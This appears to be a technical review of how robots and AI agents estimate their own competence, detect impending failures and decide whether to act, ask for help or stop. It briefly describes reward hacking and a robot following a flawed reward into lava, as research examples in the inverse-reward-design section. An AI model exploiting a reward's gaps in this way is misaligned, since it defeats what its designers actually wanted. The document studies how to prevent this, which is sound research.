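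The framework compares the agent's policy with those of a "trusted" solver, which gets more time or computing power than the agent has once deployed. It doesn't use the best possible policy as the standard because an agent that had that policy would simply use it. Before deployment, the designers run the trusted solver on many sample tasks and simulate its policies. They then train a model to predict the solver's average reward, and how much that reward varies, from features of a task such as the number of junctions. On a new task, the agent simulates its own policy and compares the results with this prediction.

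The comparison depends on how much the two sets of rewards overlap, which has the higher average, and how large the difference is relative to the range of rewards in the training tasks. The resulting score runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the agent's solver is about as good as the trusted one and lower scores mean it is worse.

The range of training rewards strongly affects a solver's score. In an artificial example, a solver with a slightly lower average reward than the trusted solver scored 0.667 when the training rewards had a range of 5, but 0.002 when they had a range of 0.05. A few training tasks with extreme rewards could therefore make a poor solver look acceptable on ordinary tasks.

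In the doughnut-truck simulations, the solver was Monte Carlo tree search, and the researchers varied how many steps ahead it looked.

| Road network | Steps ahead, trusted solver | Similar performance | Worse performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 junctions | 9 | 6 to 10 | 1 to 3 |
| 45 junctions | 25 | 22 and 28 | 1 to 19 |

A planner that looked ten steps ahead was good enough for the small network but did very badly on the large one. A company moving its truck to a bigger city could use a solver score to detect this kind of failure, even if the model of the new roads is correct.

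Planning further ahead did not always help. On the large network, a solver that planned only one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that planned 4 to 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the solvers planning further ahead detected enough danger to delay the truck, which lost points while it waited.

Those simulations compared the solvers directly, while two further experiments on the small network used predictions from neural networks trained on 341 random road networks. The trusted solver in these experiments looked eight steps ahead. In the first, the researchers varied the chance that the truck would go where it steered. A solver that looked three steps ahead did slightly better than the trusted one when this chance was 25% and slightly worse when it was 75%. A solver that looked one step ahead did moderately worse at 25% and much worse at 75%. The second experiment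 also varied how much the search explored unfamiliar moves. The trusted solver's rewards varied widely when the truck had less than a 90% chance of going where it steered, and below 65%, changing how much the search explored was unlikely to help much.

A trusted solver can evidently lose to a simpler one, so a score of 1 means only that the agent matches its benchmark. The method also describes each set of rewards by its average and spread alone, which is a rough fit for the truck because its results fall into two groups, deliveries and captures. Two policies with different capture rates could have the same average and spread, and they would then get the same score.

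### Deciding when to estimate again

An estimate made before departure can become outdated on the way. The agent could keep recalculating it, but running hundreds of new simulations may take longer than the task allows. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) proposed event-triggered reassessment, which uses a quick statistical test of the model to decide when a new estimate is worth the computing time.

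The agent saves its model's predictions for each moment of the task. As it works, it calculates a surprise index, the model's probability of an observation less likely than the one it just made. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will be 10 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but the robot is at 8 metres. The model gives about a 4.6% chance of being at least 2 metres off in either direction, so the index is 0.046. If the threshold is 0.05, the agent runs new simulations from its current position, including any obstacles it discovered, and reports a new estimate. When it tracks several variables, it uses the lowest index.

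Even with a correct model, a threshold of 0.05 triggers a false alarm in 5% of checks on each variable, or about three times a minute if the agent checks every second. A designer can reduce false alarms by assuming a wider spread in the predictions, but then real problems take longer to detect. For example, if an alarm requires an error of 2 metres, a robot that should be moving at half a metre a second but has stopped will go undetected for about four seconds.

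Conlon and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters could break the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot chose the destination with the highest estimated chance of success and used a threshold of 0.05 to decide when to make a new estimate. The researchers ran 100 deliveries for each method, with fixed obstacles and with obstacles that moved at the tenth step.

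With fixed obstacles, an estimate made only at the start worked as well as event-triggered reassessment, and both led to significantly more deliveries than choosing destinations at random. When the obstacles moved, event-triggered reassessment did significantly better than the other two methods. In another 200 runs, half started without obstacles and half with them, and the researchers added or removed obstacles at steps 10 and 30. The robot's confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. A robot that only raised alarms would not report that the task had become easier, and a supervisor might keep control longer than necessary.

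This was a favourable test because the robot's model was wrong only about where the obstacles were, and the robot could see them up to ten squares away. It based its surprise index on the craters and dust zones in view, so it could change destination before reaching them.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), by the same researchers, used the robot's position instead. A wheeled robot had to cross part of a 4-by-10-metre space, in simulation and in a laboratory. In some runs its model included a rough area on the path, in others the rough area was unexpected, and in the rest something unexpectedly blocked the way. The laboratory runs used sandbags and a cardboard box. Across 20 runs of each kind in each setting, the predictions matched the robot's observations significantly less well when the obstacle was unexpected.

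The researchers then tried seven thresholds from 0 to 1 in simulation, on a route with both kinds of obstacle. At 0, the robot made only its initial estimate, and at 1 it reassessed almost constantly. Higher thresholds reduced the error in the estimates but took more computing time. Each surprise check took 0.003 seconds on average, and each reassessment took about 46 seconds.

That is a long time compared with the standard, which was to reach the goal within 60 seconds of driving. The robot could meet this standard only because the researchers didn't count reassessment time. Each reassessment also used only ten simulated runs. If the true chance of success under the model is 50%, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

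A more serious limitation is that the researchers measured the error of the event-triggered estimates against estimates the same robot made at every step, not against its actual rate of success. The results therefore show that the event-triggered method can save computing time and stay close to constant reassessment, but not that either method's estimates are well calibrated.

In ten live demonstrations, a box blocked the robot's path, the robot stopped, and its position soon differed from the prediction. This triggered a reassessment, and the robot reported "very bad confidence". After a supervisor drove it round the box, it reported "very good confidence" and reached the goal. The standard this time was 100 seconds, including time for reassessment. The supervisor was one of the researchers, so the demonstrations don't show how other people would respond to such reports. A later section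 covers those responses.

The robot also used markers that identified the obstacles and a motion-capture system that tracked its position, which might not be available outside a laboratory. Like the progress checkers in the previous section, this method would not warn of a glass bus shelter that the sensors missed.

The best threshold depends on the penalties for delay and failure. The researchers suggest a higher one for a Mars rover, where a missed warning could end the mission, and a lower one for a food-delivery robot, which would otherwise keep stopping to reassess.

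### Treating the reward as evidence

Even an accurate model and a good solver won't help if the agent has the wrong goal. Israelsen and colleagues divide the user-intent factor into two parts: whether the agent's model covers everything relevant to the task, and whether its rewards match the user's preferences. They know of no technique that can measure coverage. For rewards, separate research offers a way for an agent to work out how far it can trust them.

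*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment they had in mind. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its designer expects only grass and dirt, so never decides how the reward should score lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava.

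The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the designed environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average value, by the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment, and β is higher for a more skilled designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the true rewards that could plausibly lie behind it. If the designed environment has no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore tells the robot nothing about lava, and the robot should remain uncertain about it.

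Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth 10, 0 or −10 points. A six-step path crosses two squares of lava, and a nine-step detour avoids them.

| Path | Lava worth 10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 14 | −6 | −26 | −6 | −26 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximises average reward goes through the lava even when it is uncertain, because averaging cancels the uncertainty out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case, which makes it take the detour.

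An agent could also use this range of rewards to estimate its own competence. If the standard is −10, the path through the lava is acceptable for two of the three possible values, so the agent would estimate its chance of meeting the designer's real standard at about 67%. An agent that trusted a written reward of 0 for lava would estimate it at 100%.

The researchers tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid world. The design environment was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test environment had 5% lava. In the simpler tests, the robot had a lava detector, but the written reward gave no reliable guidance about lava. In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector and instead received 50 numbers describing each square, and the reward came only from examples of dirt, grass and target squares. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that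 took the reward literally.

All methods did much worse when the robot first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. It had to give lava one of those labels, and sometimes it chose "target". The method can help when the robot senses something new that it has no instructions about, but it is less useful when an earlier part of the software has already labelled the new thing as something familiar.

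Another test was a simple case of avoiding reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in the designed environment, so the written reward could rely on either. In the test environment, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer would have wanted it to trust, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

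A robot that plans for the worst case will avoid a pot of gold as readily as a pool of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer. They used simple rewards, small maps and simulated designers, whose mistakes may be more random than those of real people. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the robot must also know the environment the designer had in mind, the rewards the designer could have chosen and the behaviour each would have produced. A company that no longer knows how it tested its robot couldn't supply all of this information.

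Later work has addressed some of these problems. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines the rewards as separate pieces of evidence. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, address conflicts between two sources. The usual Bayesian method multiplies the evidence from each, which can mislead an agent if the assumptions behind one source are false. Their method instead makes the agent less certain, and in a toy environment it balanced caution and use of the evidence well.

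Designers often find gaps in a reward by trial and error. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes the usual cycle, in which designers write a reward for some environments, find another environment where it fails, add that environment to the set and rewrite the reward. The cycle can continue after deployment, when customers encounter the failures.

Two systems automate more of the design work. *RDA* (2026) starts from an instruction, such as text or video, and searches for the reward that trains the policy closest to that instruction. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a task description, selects what the reward should measure, and uses questions about preferences to narrow down the weights. These questions can improve a reward before anyone uses the robot. But if they cover only grass and dirt, the answers can't determine how bad lava is, and the robot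 would still need a record of what the questions left out.

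## Learning to predict failure from past attempts

A separate program can learn to predict which of a policy's attempts are likely to fail, using recordings and results from past attempts. This works even when a learned policy comes with neither a list of assumptions to check nor a model of the task for simulating outcomes.

Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, built an early and simple version. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, so that similar places have similar lists. The robot measures the distance d between the current place and the most similar one in its memory, then calculates the probability that it knows the place:

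P(known) = exp(−d²/S²).

The researchers used a large collection of photographs to set S so that a typical place and its nearest neighbour, such as a park and a forest, get 50%. If S is 12, a distance of 5 gives 84%, 10 gives 50% and 20 gives 6%.

If the probability is low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer with the image. If the probability is high, it reuses the answer for the most similar place. The researchers demonstrated this on images from a robot driving through an office building, where the task was to find people. The person answered that the robot was competent in the corridors, where people stood in plain view, but not in a lab room, where people were sitting down or behind desks. On a second trip along the route, the robot reused both answers without asking again.

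A single route can't show how often such a method is right. The formula also equates familiarity with competence, so in a corridor identical to one marked "competent", the robot would report complete confidence even if it missed a third of the people there. More recent predictors avoid this by learning from the results of many attempts.

### From recordings to an alarm

A typical failure predictor for a learned policy works like this:

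1. The policy attempts a set of tasks many times, and a computer records signals at every step.
2. A person or a simulator labels each attempt a success or a failure, according to the competence standard.
3. A small neural network learns to give higher scores to failed attempts.
4. Engineers choose an alarm threshold using attempts that the network did not train on.
5. In use, the network updates its score at every step and raises an alarm if the score passes the threshold.

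The signals can come from several places.

| Signal | Possible sign of failure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | The cup is on the floor | Harmless changes in the scene also alter the images |
| The policy's internal features, the numbers it computes between image and movement | The numbers resemble those from earlier failures | Engineers need access to the inside of the policy |
| Disagreement among sampled actions | Ten requests for the next movement give ten different answers | Sampling takes time |
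| The planned movements | Each new plan contradicts the last one | A smooth movement to the wrong place looks normal |

Sampling can take considerable time. In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that generating ten samples instead of one took about 1.5 times as long with π0 and 2.2 times as long with π0-FAST, a variant of the same model. Their own detector, which uses internal features, added less than a millisecond.

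A label usually covers the whole attempt. If a robot drops a pot after 40 seconds, the first 39 seconds also count as failure. Nobody has to mark when things went wrong, but an early score partly reflects how often similar attempts fail. The label also builds in the competence standard. If a dispatcher extended the time limit, engineers would have to relabel the old attempts and retrain the predictor, whereas assumption-alignment tracking could give a new estimate straight away.

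The length of a recording can also show whether the attempt succeeded. The LIBERO simulator stops a successful attempt as soon as the robot finishes but lets a failed one run until the time limit, so a detector could separate the two perfectly just by counting seconds. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues evaluated every attempt at the length of the shortest one for the same task.

### Unfamiliar scenes and failing attempts

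Some detectors flag unfamiliar inputs, and others are designed to predict failure directly. Suppose a kitchen robot has learned to put mugs on a shelf. One day the table is covered with an unfamiliar striped cloth, and the robot shelves the mug as usual. The next day the cloth is gone and everything looks normal, but the mug is slightly greasy and slips out of the gripper. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise an alarm on the first day but could miss the problem on the second until the mug fell.

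Suppose the robot makes 100 attempts. It fails 4 of the 20 in unfamiliar scenes and 6 of the 80 in familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would raise 20 alarms, 16 of them for attempts that succeed, and would miss 6 of the 10 failures. Its alarms are somewhat informative, since attempts in unfamiliar scenes fail more than twice as often, but no improvement in recognising unfamiliar scenes would make it a good predictor of failure.

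Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, define their target by the outcome of the task alone. They point out that an adaptable policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene, and a takeover would then only disrupt it. They also note that slips, blocked views and accumulating errors often cause failures in ordinary scenes.

Looking for unfamiliar inputs requires no data from failed attempts, which may be too varied to cover. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a detector that also needs no failed attempts but is meant to raise fewer false alarms. It looks for unfamiliarity in the policy's internal representation of an image instead of the image itself, and for several unfamiliar observations in a row. It also measures how uncertain the policy is about its next movements.

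### Internal features or movements

Gu and colleagues trained their detector, SAFE, on both successes and failures. They thought a policy's internal features might look similar whenever it is failing, whatever the task. They tested SAFE with three vision-language-action models in simulation. These tests included ten long LIBERO tasks with 50 attempts each. They also tested it on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, using 30 successes and 30 failures per task. In each test, they kept some tasks out of the training data.

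In simulation, one version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.81 on the tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones, where guessing would give 0.5. On the real arm, the figures were 0.87 and 0.64. The researchers suggest that the drop was larger on the real arm because the tasks there were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

Scores based on the probabilities that a policy assigns to its own movements did worse. On familiar simulated tasks, their AUROC averaged 0.48 to 0.56, which is close to random guessing and consistent with Godwin's result for OpenVLA in the first section.

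People watched recordings of failed attempts and marked when they would have stepped in. SAFE often raised the alarm before that point. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, and a false-alarm target of 15%, it predicted 40% of the failures after only the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so those predictions presumably reflected the task or the starting position and were in effect estimates made before the task. Other failed attempts looked fine until time ran out, and the researchers think failures like these are hard for any detector to predict.

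Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the overlapping parts disagree and how large the planned movements are. A small network then predicts failure from these two numbers, the time elapsed and a description of the task, without using images or internal features.

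The table shows each detector's AUROC when it could use only the first quarter of an attempt. Both detectors were trained on the same 50 attempts per task. GR00T is another vision-language-action model, and RoboCasa is a set of simulated household tasks.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE, trained tasks | ActProbe, trained tasks | SAFE, new tasks | ActProbe, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.589 | 0.714 |
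| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.809 | 0.763 | 0.679 | 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.742 | 0.774 | 0.615 | 0.763 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.737 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.738 |

Each detector is better in two rows on trained tasks, but ActProbe is better in all four on new tasks, by an average of 9 percentage points. The researchers think this is because internal features mix the appearance of a scene with the policy's behaviour, so a small network can learn what the difficult training tasks look like. Hesitant or oversized movements are more similar across tasks. But ActProbe would have little evidence of failure if a policy moved smoothly and confidently towards the wrong mug.

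All of these detectors judge the attempt so far. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast. One network learns from successes and failures to judge the risk in the current scene, and another predicts how a proposed movement would change that scene, so the robot can get a warning before making it.

### Learning from successes alone

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a detector called FAIL-Detect without any failed attempts. Of the several scores they compared, the most consistent came from a network that learns to convert observations from successful attempts into a standard kind of random noise. When an observation is unlike the training data, the network's output tends to be larger than such noise typically is, and the score is the output's squared length. FAIL-Detect therefore detects unfamiliar inputs and treats them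 as signs of failure.

The simulated tasks were putting a nut on a peg, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. With one type of policy, the researchers tested each task on 1,000 attempts in familiar conditions and 2,000 in which they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through. A real two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill, with 20 or 50 test attempts per condition. They changed the folding task by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula beside it, and the cleaning task by supplying a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones.

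Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of failures that a detector catches and the percentage of successes that it doesn't flag. A detector that always raises an alarm gets 50%. FAIL-Detect reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Those averages use whichever score did best in each test, so an engineer who has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The alarms usually came before a typical successful attempt would have finished.

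In simulation, FAIL-Detect's main score took about 0.04 seconds per step to compute, while a competing method that compares 256 sampled plans took 1.45 seconds. However, the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

### A score from the policy's own planning

EqC, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, builds the detector into the policy. The policy starts each plan as random numbers and improves it in ten steps. Each step aims to increase a quantity that the researchers call energy, which is higher for better plans. From demonstrations, the policy learns how much the energy should still rise at each point on the way from noise to a finished plan. The failure score measures how far the actual rise departs from this:

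U = average over the steps of |(E_final − E_k)/D − C(τ_k)|.

Here E_k is the energy at step k, E_final is the energy of the finished plan, D is the squared distance between the initial noise and the finished plan, and τ_k is the share of that distance covered so far. C(τ_k) is the rise in energy that should remain. A high score suggests that the demonstrations give the policy little support in the current situation. The researchers did not use failed attempts to train this score, but they did use them to choose the rule for raising an alarm.

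The tests used about 12,030 simulated attempts on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, the extension that varies the camera, lighting and other conditions. A tenth of these were used to set the threshold, and the rest to test it. In the main results, an alarm went off only after 11 consecutive plans scored above the threshold. Diff-DAgger, the comparison method, adds noise to a finished plan and checks how well the policy can recover the original.

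| Policy and detector | AUROC | Failures caught | False alarms | Time saved on failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 with Diff-DAgger | 0.843 | 61.3% | 10.2% | 33.3% |
| EqC's policy with Diff-DAgger | 0.889 | 72.8% | 8.8% | 42.1% |
| EqC's policy and score | 0.924 | 77.9% | 8.5% | 45.5% |

The policy change appears to account for more than half of the improvement on every measure (middle row), and the new score for the rest. A designer can trade missed failures against false alarms. With a lower threshold and 12 consecutive plans, EqC caught 87.5% of failures but raised false alarms in 18.3% of successes.

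Such an alarm is less useful when the robot rarely fails. About 29% of these attempts failed, so 1,000 attempts would produce roughly 226 correct alarms and 60 false ones. If only 5% of attempts failed and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 1,000 attempts would produce about 39 correct alarms and 81 false ones. About two in three alarms would then be false, and the people who respond to them might stop paying attention.

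In 25 successful and 25 failed attempts by a real robot to stack blocks, the score stayed low during the successes and rose early in the failures. Diff-DAgger's scores for successes and failures overlapped for most of the task.

They also used the alarms to collect training data. When the score stayed too high, an expert (in one test, a language model) took over and finished the task, and the policy then trained on the recording. After 30 such recordings, average success at stacking blocks rose from 0% to 96.7%, compared with 58.3% when a skilled person decided when to step in and the policy trained on the same amount of data. In a garment-folding task, 12 recordings raised success from 30% to 98.3%, compared with 55.0% when a person decided. EqC's alarms therefore seem to pick out moments from which the policy can learn a lot, although the evidence comes from only two tasks, each repeated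 three times with 20 trials of the final policy per repetition.

In the LIBERO-Plus tests, the policy had not trained on the changed conditions, but the researchers set the threshold using attempts from all of them, in the same proportions as in the test. A robot that meets a new kind of change wouldn't have that advantage.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold from past scores with a guarantee on the rate of false alarms. Suppose engineers have 99 successful runs that the detector did not train on, and they want false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. They take the highest score from each run, since one step above the threshold is enough to raise an alarm, and sort these 99 scores from smallest to largest. The threshold's position in the list is

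⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95,

where n is the number of runs, α is the false-alarm target and the brackets mean rounding up. So the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

This works because, if the next successful run resembles the 99 others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds regardless of how the detector works or what pattern its scores follow.

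ActProbe uses a single threshold of this kind, with a default target of 15%. SAFE and FAIL-Detect use one that changes during the attempt, because normal scores can rise or fall as a task progresses.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random scores would meet the 5% target and catch about 5% of failures. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. For a particular set, the actual false-alarm rate will usually be between 2% and 9%.

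The method also needs at least 19 runs to meet a 5% target. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score, and with fewer, no score in the list is high enough. In one real-robot test, Xu and colleagues had only 12 successful runs for setting the width of their alarm band. Even if they used the highest value, they could only guarantee a rate of at most 1 in 13, or about 7.7%.

### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

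The guarantee also depends on new successful runs resembling those used to set the threshold. This condition, called exchangeability, means that every ordering of the old and new successful runs is equally likely. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that its detector's guarantee applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary reasons why exchangeability fails in use, including worn hardware, drifting sensors, and changes in the surroundings or in operator behavior.

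The false alarm rate can rise even when none of the conditions are new. Suppose a robot works on wood and carpet, and false alarms occur in 2% of successful runs on wood and 20% on carpet. If a sixth of the calibration runs were on carpet, the overall rate is 5%. If the robot then moves to a building where half the runs are on carpet, the overall rate rises to 11%, although the rate on each surface is the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this problem and the usual remedy, which is to give more weight to calibration data from the kinds of cases that have become more common. Engineers need some way to estimate the new mix to do this.

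Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones. False alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. None of the other detectors they tested met the target consistently either.

Xu and colleagues found a more serious problem on their real robot. In simulation, thresholds set under familiar conditions had worked well even after the camera moved. But when the real robot was given a crumpled towel or a green one, most of the scores they tried did worse, and some at times flagged most attempts as failures. The robot successfully folded the crumpled towel in 29 of 50 attempts, so a detector that flagged every attempt would have been wrong more than half the time. The successful attempts were often slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. That might suit a customer who cares about smooth movement, but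 it changes the standard for competence.

Setting a separate threshold for each condition helped, but it required first collecting 17 to 20 successful attempts in the changed conditions. A company can do that for a new towel it has bought, but not for a change it doesn't know about.

The guarantee can fail by a wide margin. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks before and after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the data. Each prediction was a set of possible answers, and 90% of the sets were meant to contain the right one. Depending on the task, between 84% and 99.9% did on data like the calibration data, and between 12% and 100% did on the later data. Standard tests for a change in the data could not distinguish the tasks that were hardly affected from those where far fewer sets contained the right answer.

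In robotics, the opposite error can also occur. If a change lowers the scores of failing attempts, fewer of them reach the threshold and the robot raises fewer alarms, which may look like an improvement to the people supervising it.

### Tasks without past attempts

All of these detectors need recordings of the policy at work, which don't exist for an entirely new job. In *iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent reads a description of a robot and judges whether the robot can do a job. Software generates this description as a text file from the robot's technical specification and its running programs. The file covers the robot's body, sensors and commands, and marks anything the evidence can't establish as "unknown". For example, it notes that a successful gripper command shows only that the fingers moved as instructed. It lists whether the robot is still holding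 the object as unknown, because no sensor can detect this.

Given a request, the agent compares what the job requires with this file, a map of nearby objects, and the software that is running. It then either writes a program for the job or reports that something prevents it. If the program fails, the agent can revise its assumptions and try again.

In the main experiment, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had to make a simulated one-armed robot pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. With the file, it produced a working program in 50.4 minutes, and 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp the can succeeded. Without the file, it reached the 110-minute limit after 19 failed grasps. The agent with the file then spent 94.5 minutes adapting its program to move a cube to the other side of a table. It kept the checks it had written after earlier failures, so it too learned from past attempts, though from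 a few dozen rather than thousands.

The comparison is one run with the file and one without, on one simulated robot, so chance could account for much of the difference. It also measures how well the file helps an agent write a program rather than how well the agent judges its competence. The robot could do both jobs. To test the agent's judgement, the researchers would also need to give the agent jobs that the robot can't do and count how often the agent says so.

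## Deciding whether to act, ask for help or stop

An agent that puts its chance of success at 75% still has to decide whether to go ahead. In the second section's example, a success is worth 10, a failure −50 and calling a human −2, which leaves the task undone. If p is the chance of success, acting is worth

10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

on average. That beats −2 only when p is above 0.8, so at 75% the agent should ask. In general, if a success is worth S, a failure loses F and asking costs c, the agent should act when

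p > (F − c)/(S + F).

A worse failure raises this threshold. If a failure lost 500 points, the agent would need an almost 98% chance of success. The threshold also depends on the help available. The table shows this for the original payoffs, assuming each minute of waiting loses 1 point.

| Help available | Value of asking | Act if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| A person answers at once, and the task stays undone | −2 | 80% |
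| The same, after six minutes | −8 | 70% |
| The same, after half an hour | −32 | 30% |
| A person takes over at once and always succeeds | 8 | 97% |
| A person takes over at once and succeeds 90% of the time | 2 | 87% |

Slow help makes risky actions look better. With a half-hour wait, an agent following the rule goes ahead on a 31% chance of success. A safe way to give up prevents this. If a sidewalk robot can park and abandon the delivery for a loss of 3, it never has to accept an expected outcome worse than −3, so its threshold for acting can't fall below about 78%, however slow the help is.

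### Attempting fewer tasks

The decision rule works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated. If they aren't, engineers can still try several cut-offs on past cases and choose how many attempts to give up for a lower failure rate. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, propose choosing the cut-off with the lowest average cost:

cost = C_err × risk × coverage + C_def × (1 − coverage).

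Coverage is the share of cases in which the robot acts, risk is the share of those cases that go wrong, C_err is the penalty for an error, and C_def is the penalty for deferring to a fallback. In the payoff example, a failure is 60 worse than a success and asking is 12 worse, so C_err is five times C_def. The robot should therefore act when its chance of error is below 20%, which is equivalent to the earlier 80% rule.

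Gaus and colleagues tested this on software that recognises what a person is doing, which an assistive robot might need to know before it helps. On EGO4D, a set of recordings from the wearer's point of view, the software was wrong in 36.5% of all cases and in 19.9% of the tenth where it was most confident. With the payoffs above, acting only on that tenth is worth −1.94 on average and asking is worth −2, so the robot would do about as well by asking every time.

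The researchers also tested how good the model has to be before its uncertainty is useful. They trained versions of differing accuracy, using between 5% and 70% of the training data, and checked whether higher uncertainty went with more errors. They called a model competent for this purpose once the relationship was reliably positive and varied little between training runs.

| Data set | Number of activities | Accuracy needed | Accuracy of the main model |
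|---|---|---|---|
| GTEA | 20 | about 33% | 46% |
| EGO4D | 7 | about 58% | 63.5% |
| iAssist | 8 | about 70% | 96.5% |

Below these levels, uncertainty was a weak and unstable guide to errors. A self-estimate is therefore unlikely to make up for an agent's poor performance, because the agents that most need one are the least able to produce it. The levels are not universal, though, and exceeding one doesn't guarantee that uncertainty will help identify errors. The GTEA model was well above its level, but when the researchers removed half the frames from its test recordings, acting only on the more confident cases did not reduce its error rate.

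When accuracy was above the required level, the choice of uncertainty score hardly mattered. On EGO4D, seven scores, including some that needed many runs of the model, led to the same decision in at least about 98% of cases when each was set to act equally often. The cut-off for acting mattered far more. In a simple simulation where a robot had to steer through a passage, the collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2% as the researchers let the robot act more often. Collisions and costs also rose substantially when they changed the fallback from waiting safely to driving straight on.

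### Learning how much autonomy to use

A single cut-off treats every situation alike, and it offers the agent only two choices. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, let a robot choose among four levels of autonomy and learn which one suits each situation:

- no autonomy, where a person performs the action
- verified autonomy, where the robot asks permission before the action
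- supervised autonomy, where the robot acts while a person watches and can override it
- unsupervised autonomy, where nobody is involved

The robot records every approval, refusal and override, and uses them to predict how people will respond next time. Its planner then chooses an action and a level together to minimize the total penalty, which includes a penalty for using people's time. Suppose the penalty is 3 for asking permission to open a door and 8 for having a person open it. If the robot predicts a 90% chance of approval, asking first has an average penalty of 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.8, plus the penalty for the robot's own effort. If it predicts only a 30% chance, the average rises to 8.6, so it should call the person straight away.

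An autonomy profile sets which levels of autonomy the robot may use in each situation, and the robot needs a person's permission to try any other level. Without that rule, the robot might try a dangerous crossing alone before learning that it is dangerous.

In simulation, a campus delivery robot had to handle road crossings and coloured doors. The colours showed which doors it was allowed to open, but their meaning changed from building to building, so the robot could learn it only from people's responses. On its first trip, it asked permission for 45.8% of its actions. By the 150th trip on the same route, after about 275 responses, it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. When the start and destination changed every time, the robot needed about 375 responses and 450 trips to find the best level of autonomy almost everywhere.

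Basich and colleagues define competence as the most efficient level of autonomy given how people actually respond. Competence therefore depends on both the robot and its supervisor, so a supervisor who underrates the robot makes it less competent. In their example, a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart. If the supervisor correctly approves only the push doors, the answers will seem random to the robot. The robot will still settle on a suitable level of autonomy, though it may be low.

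The method assumes that people's responses eventually follow a fixed pattern, which requires the robot's abilities to stay the same, a serious limitation when conditions change. The robot gets no feedback when it works unsupervised, so if its door-opening arm wears out after it has learned to work alone, nobody is there to override it. To address this, a company could have someone watch a sample of the unsupervised actions.

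### Asking when several plans remain plausible

A robot can also be unsure what its user wants. If someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, skill at moving bowls won't settle which to choose. KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced for robots that plan with a language model, works like this:

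1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a score.
3. The software discards every option below a cut-off, which it has set by conformal prediction, the method from the previous section, using 400 earlier scenarios.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

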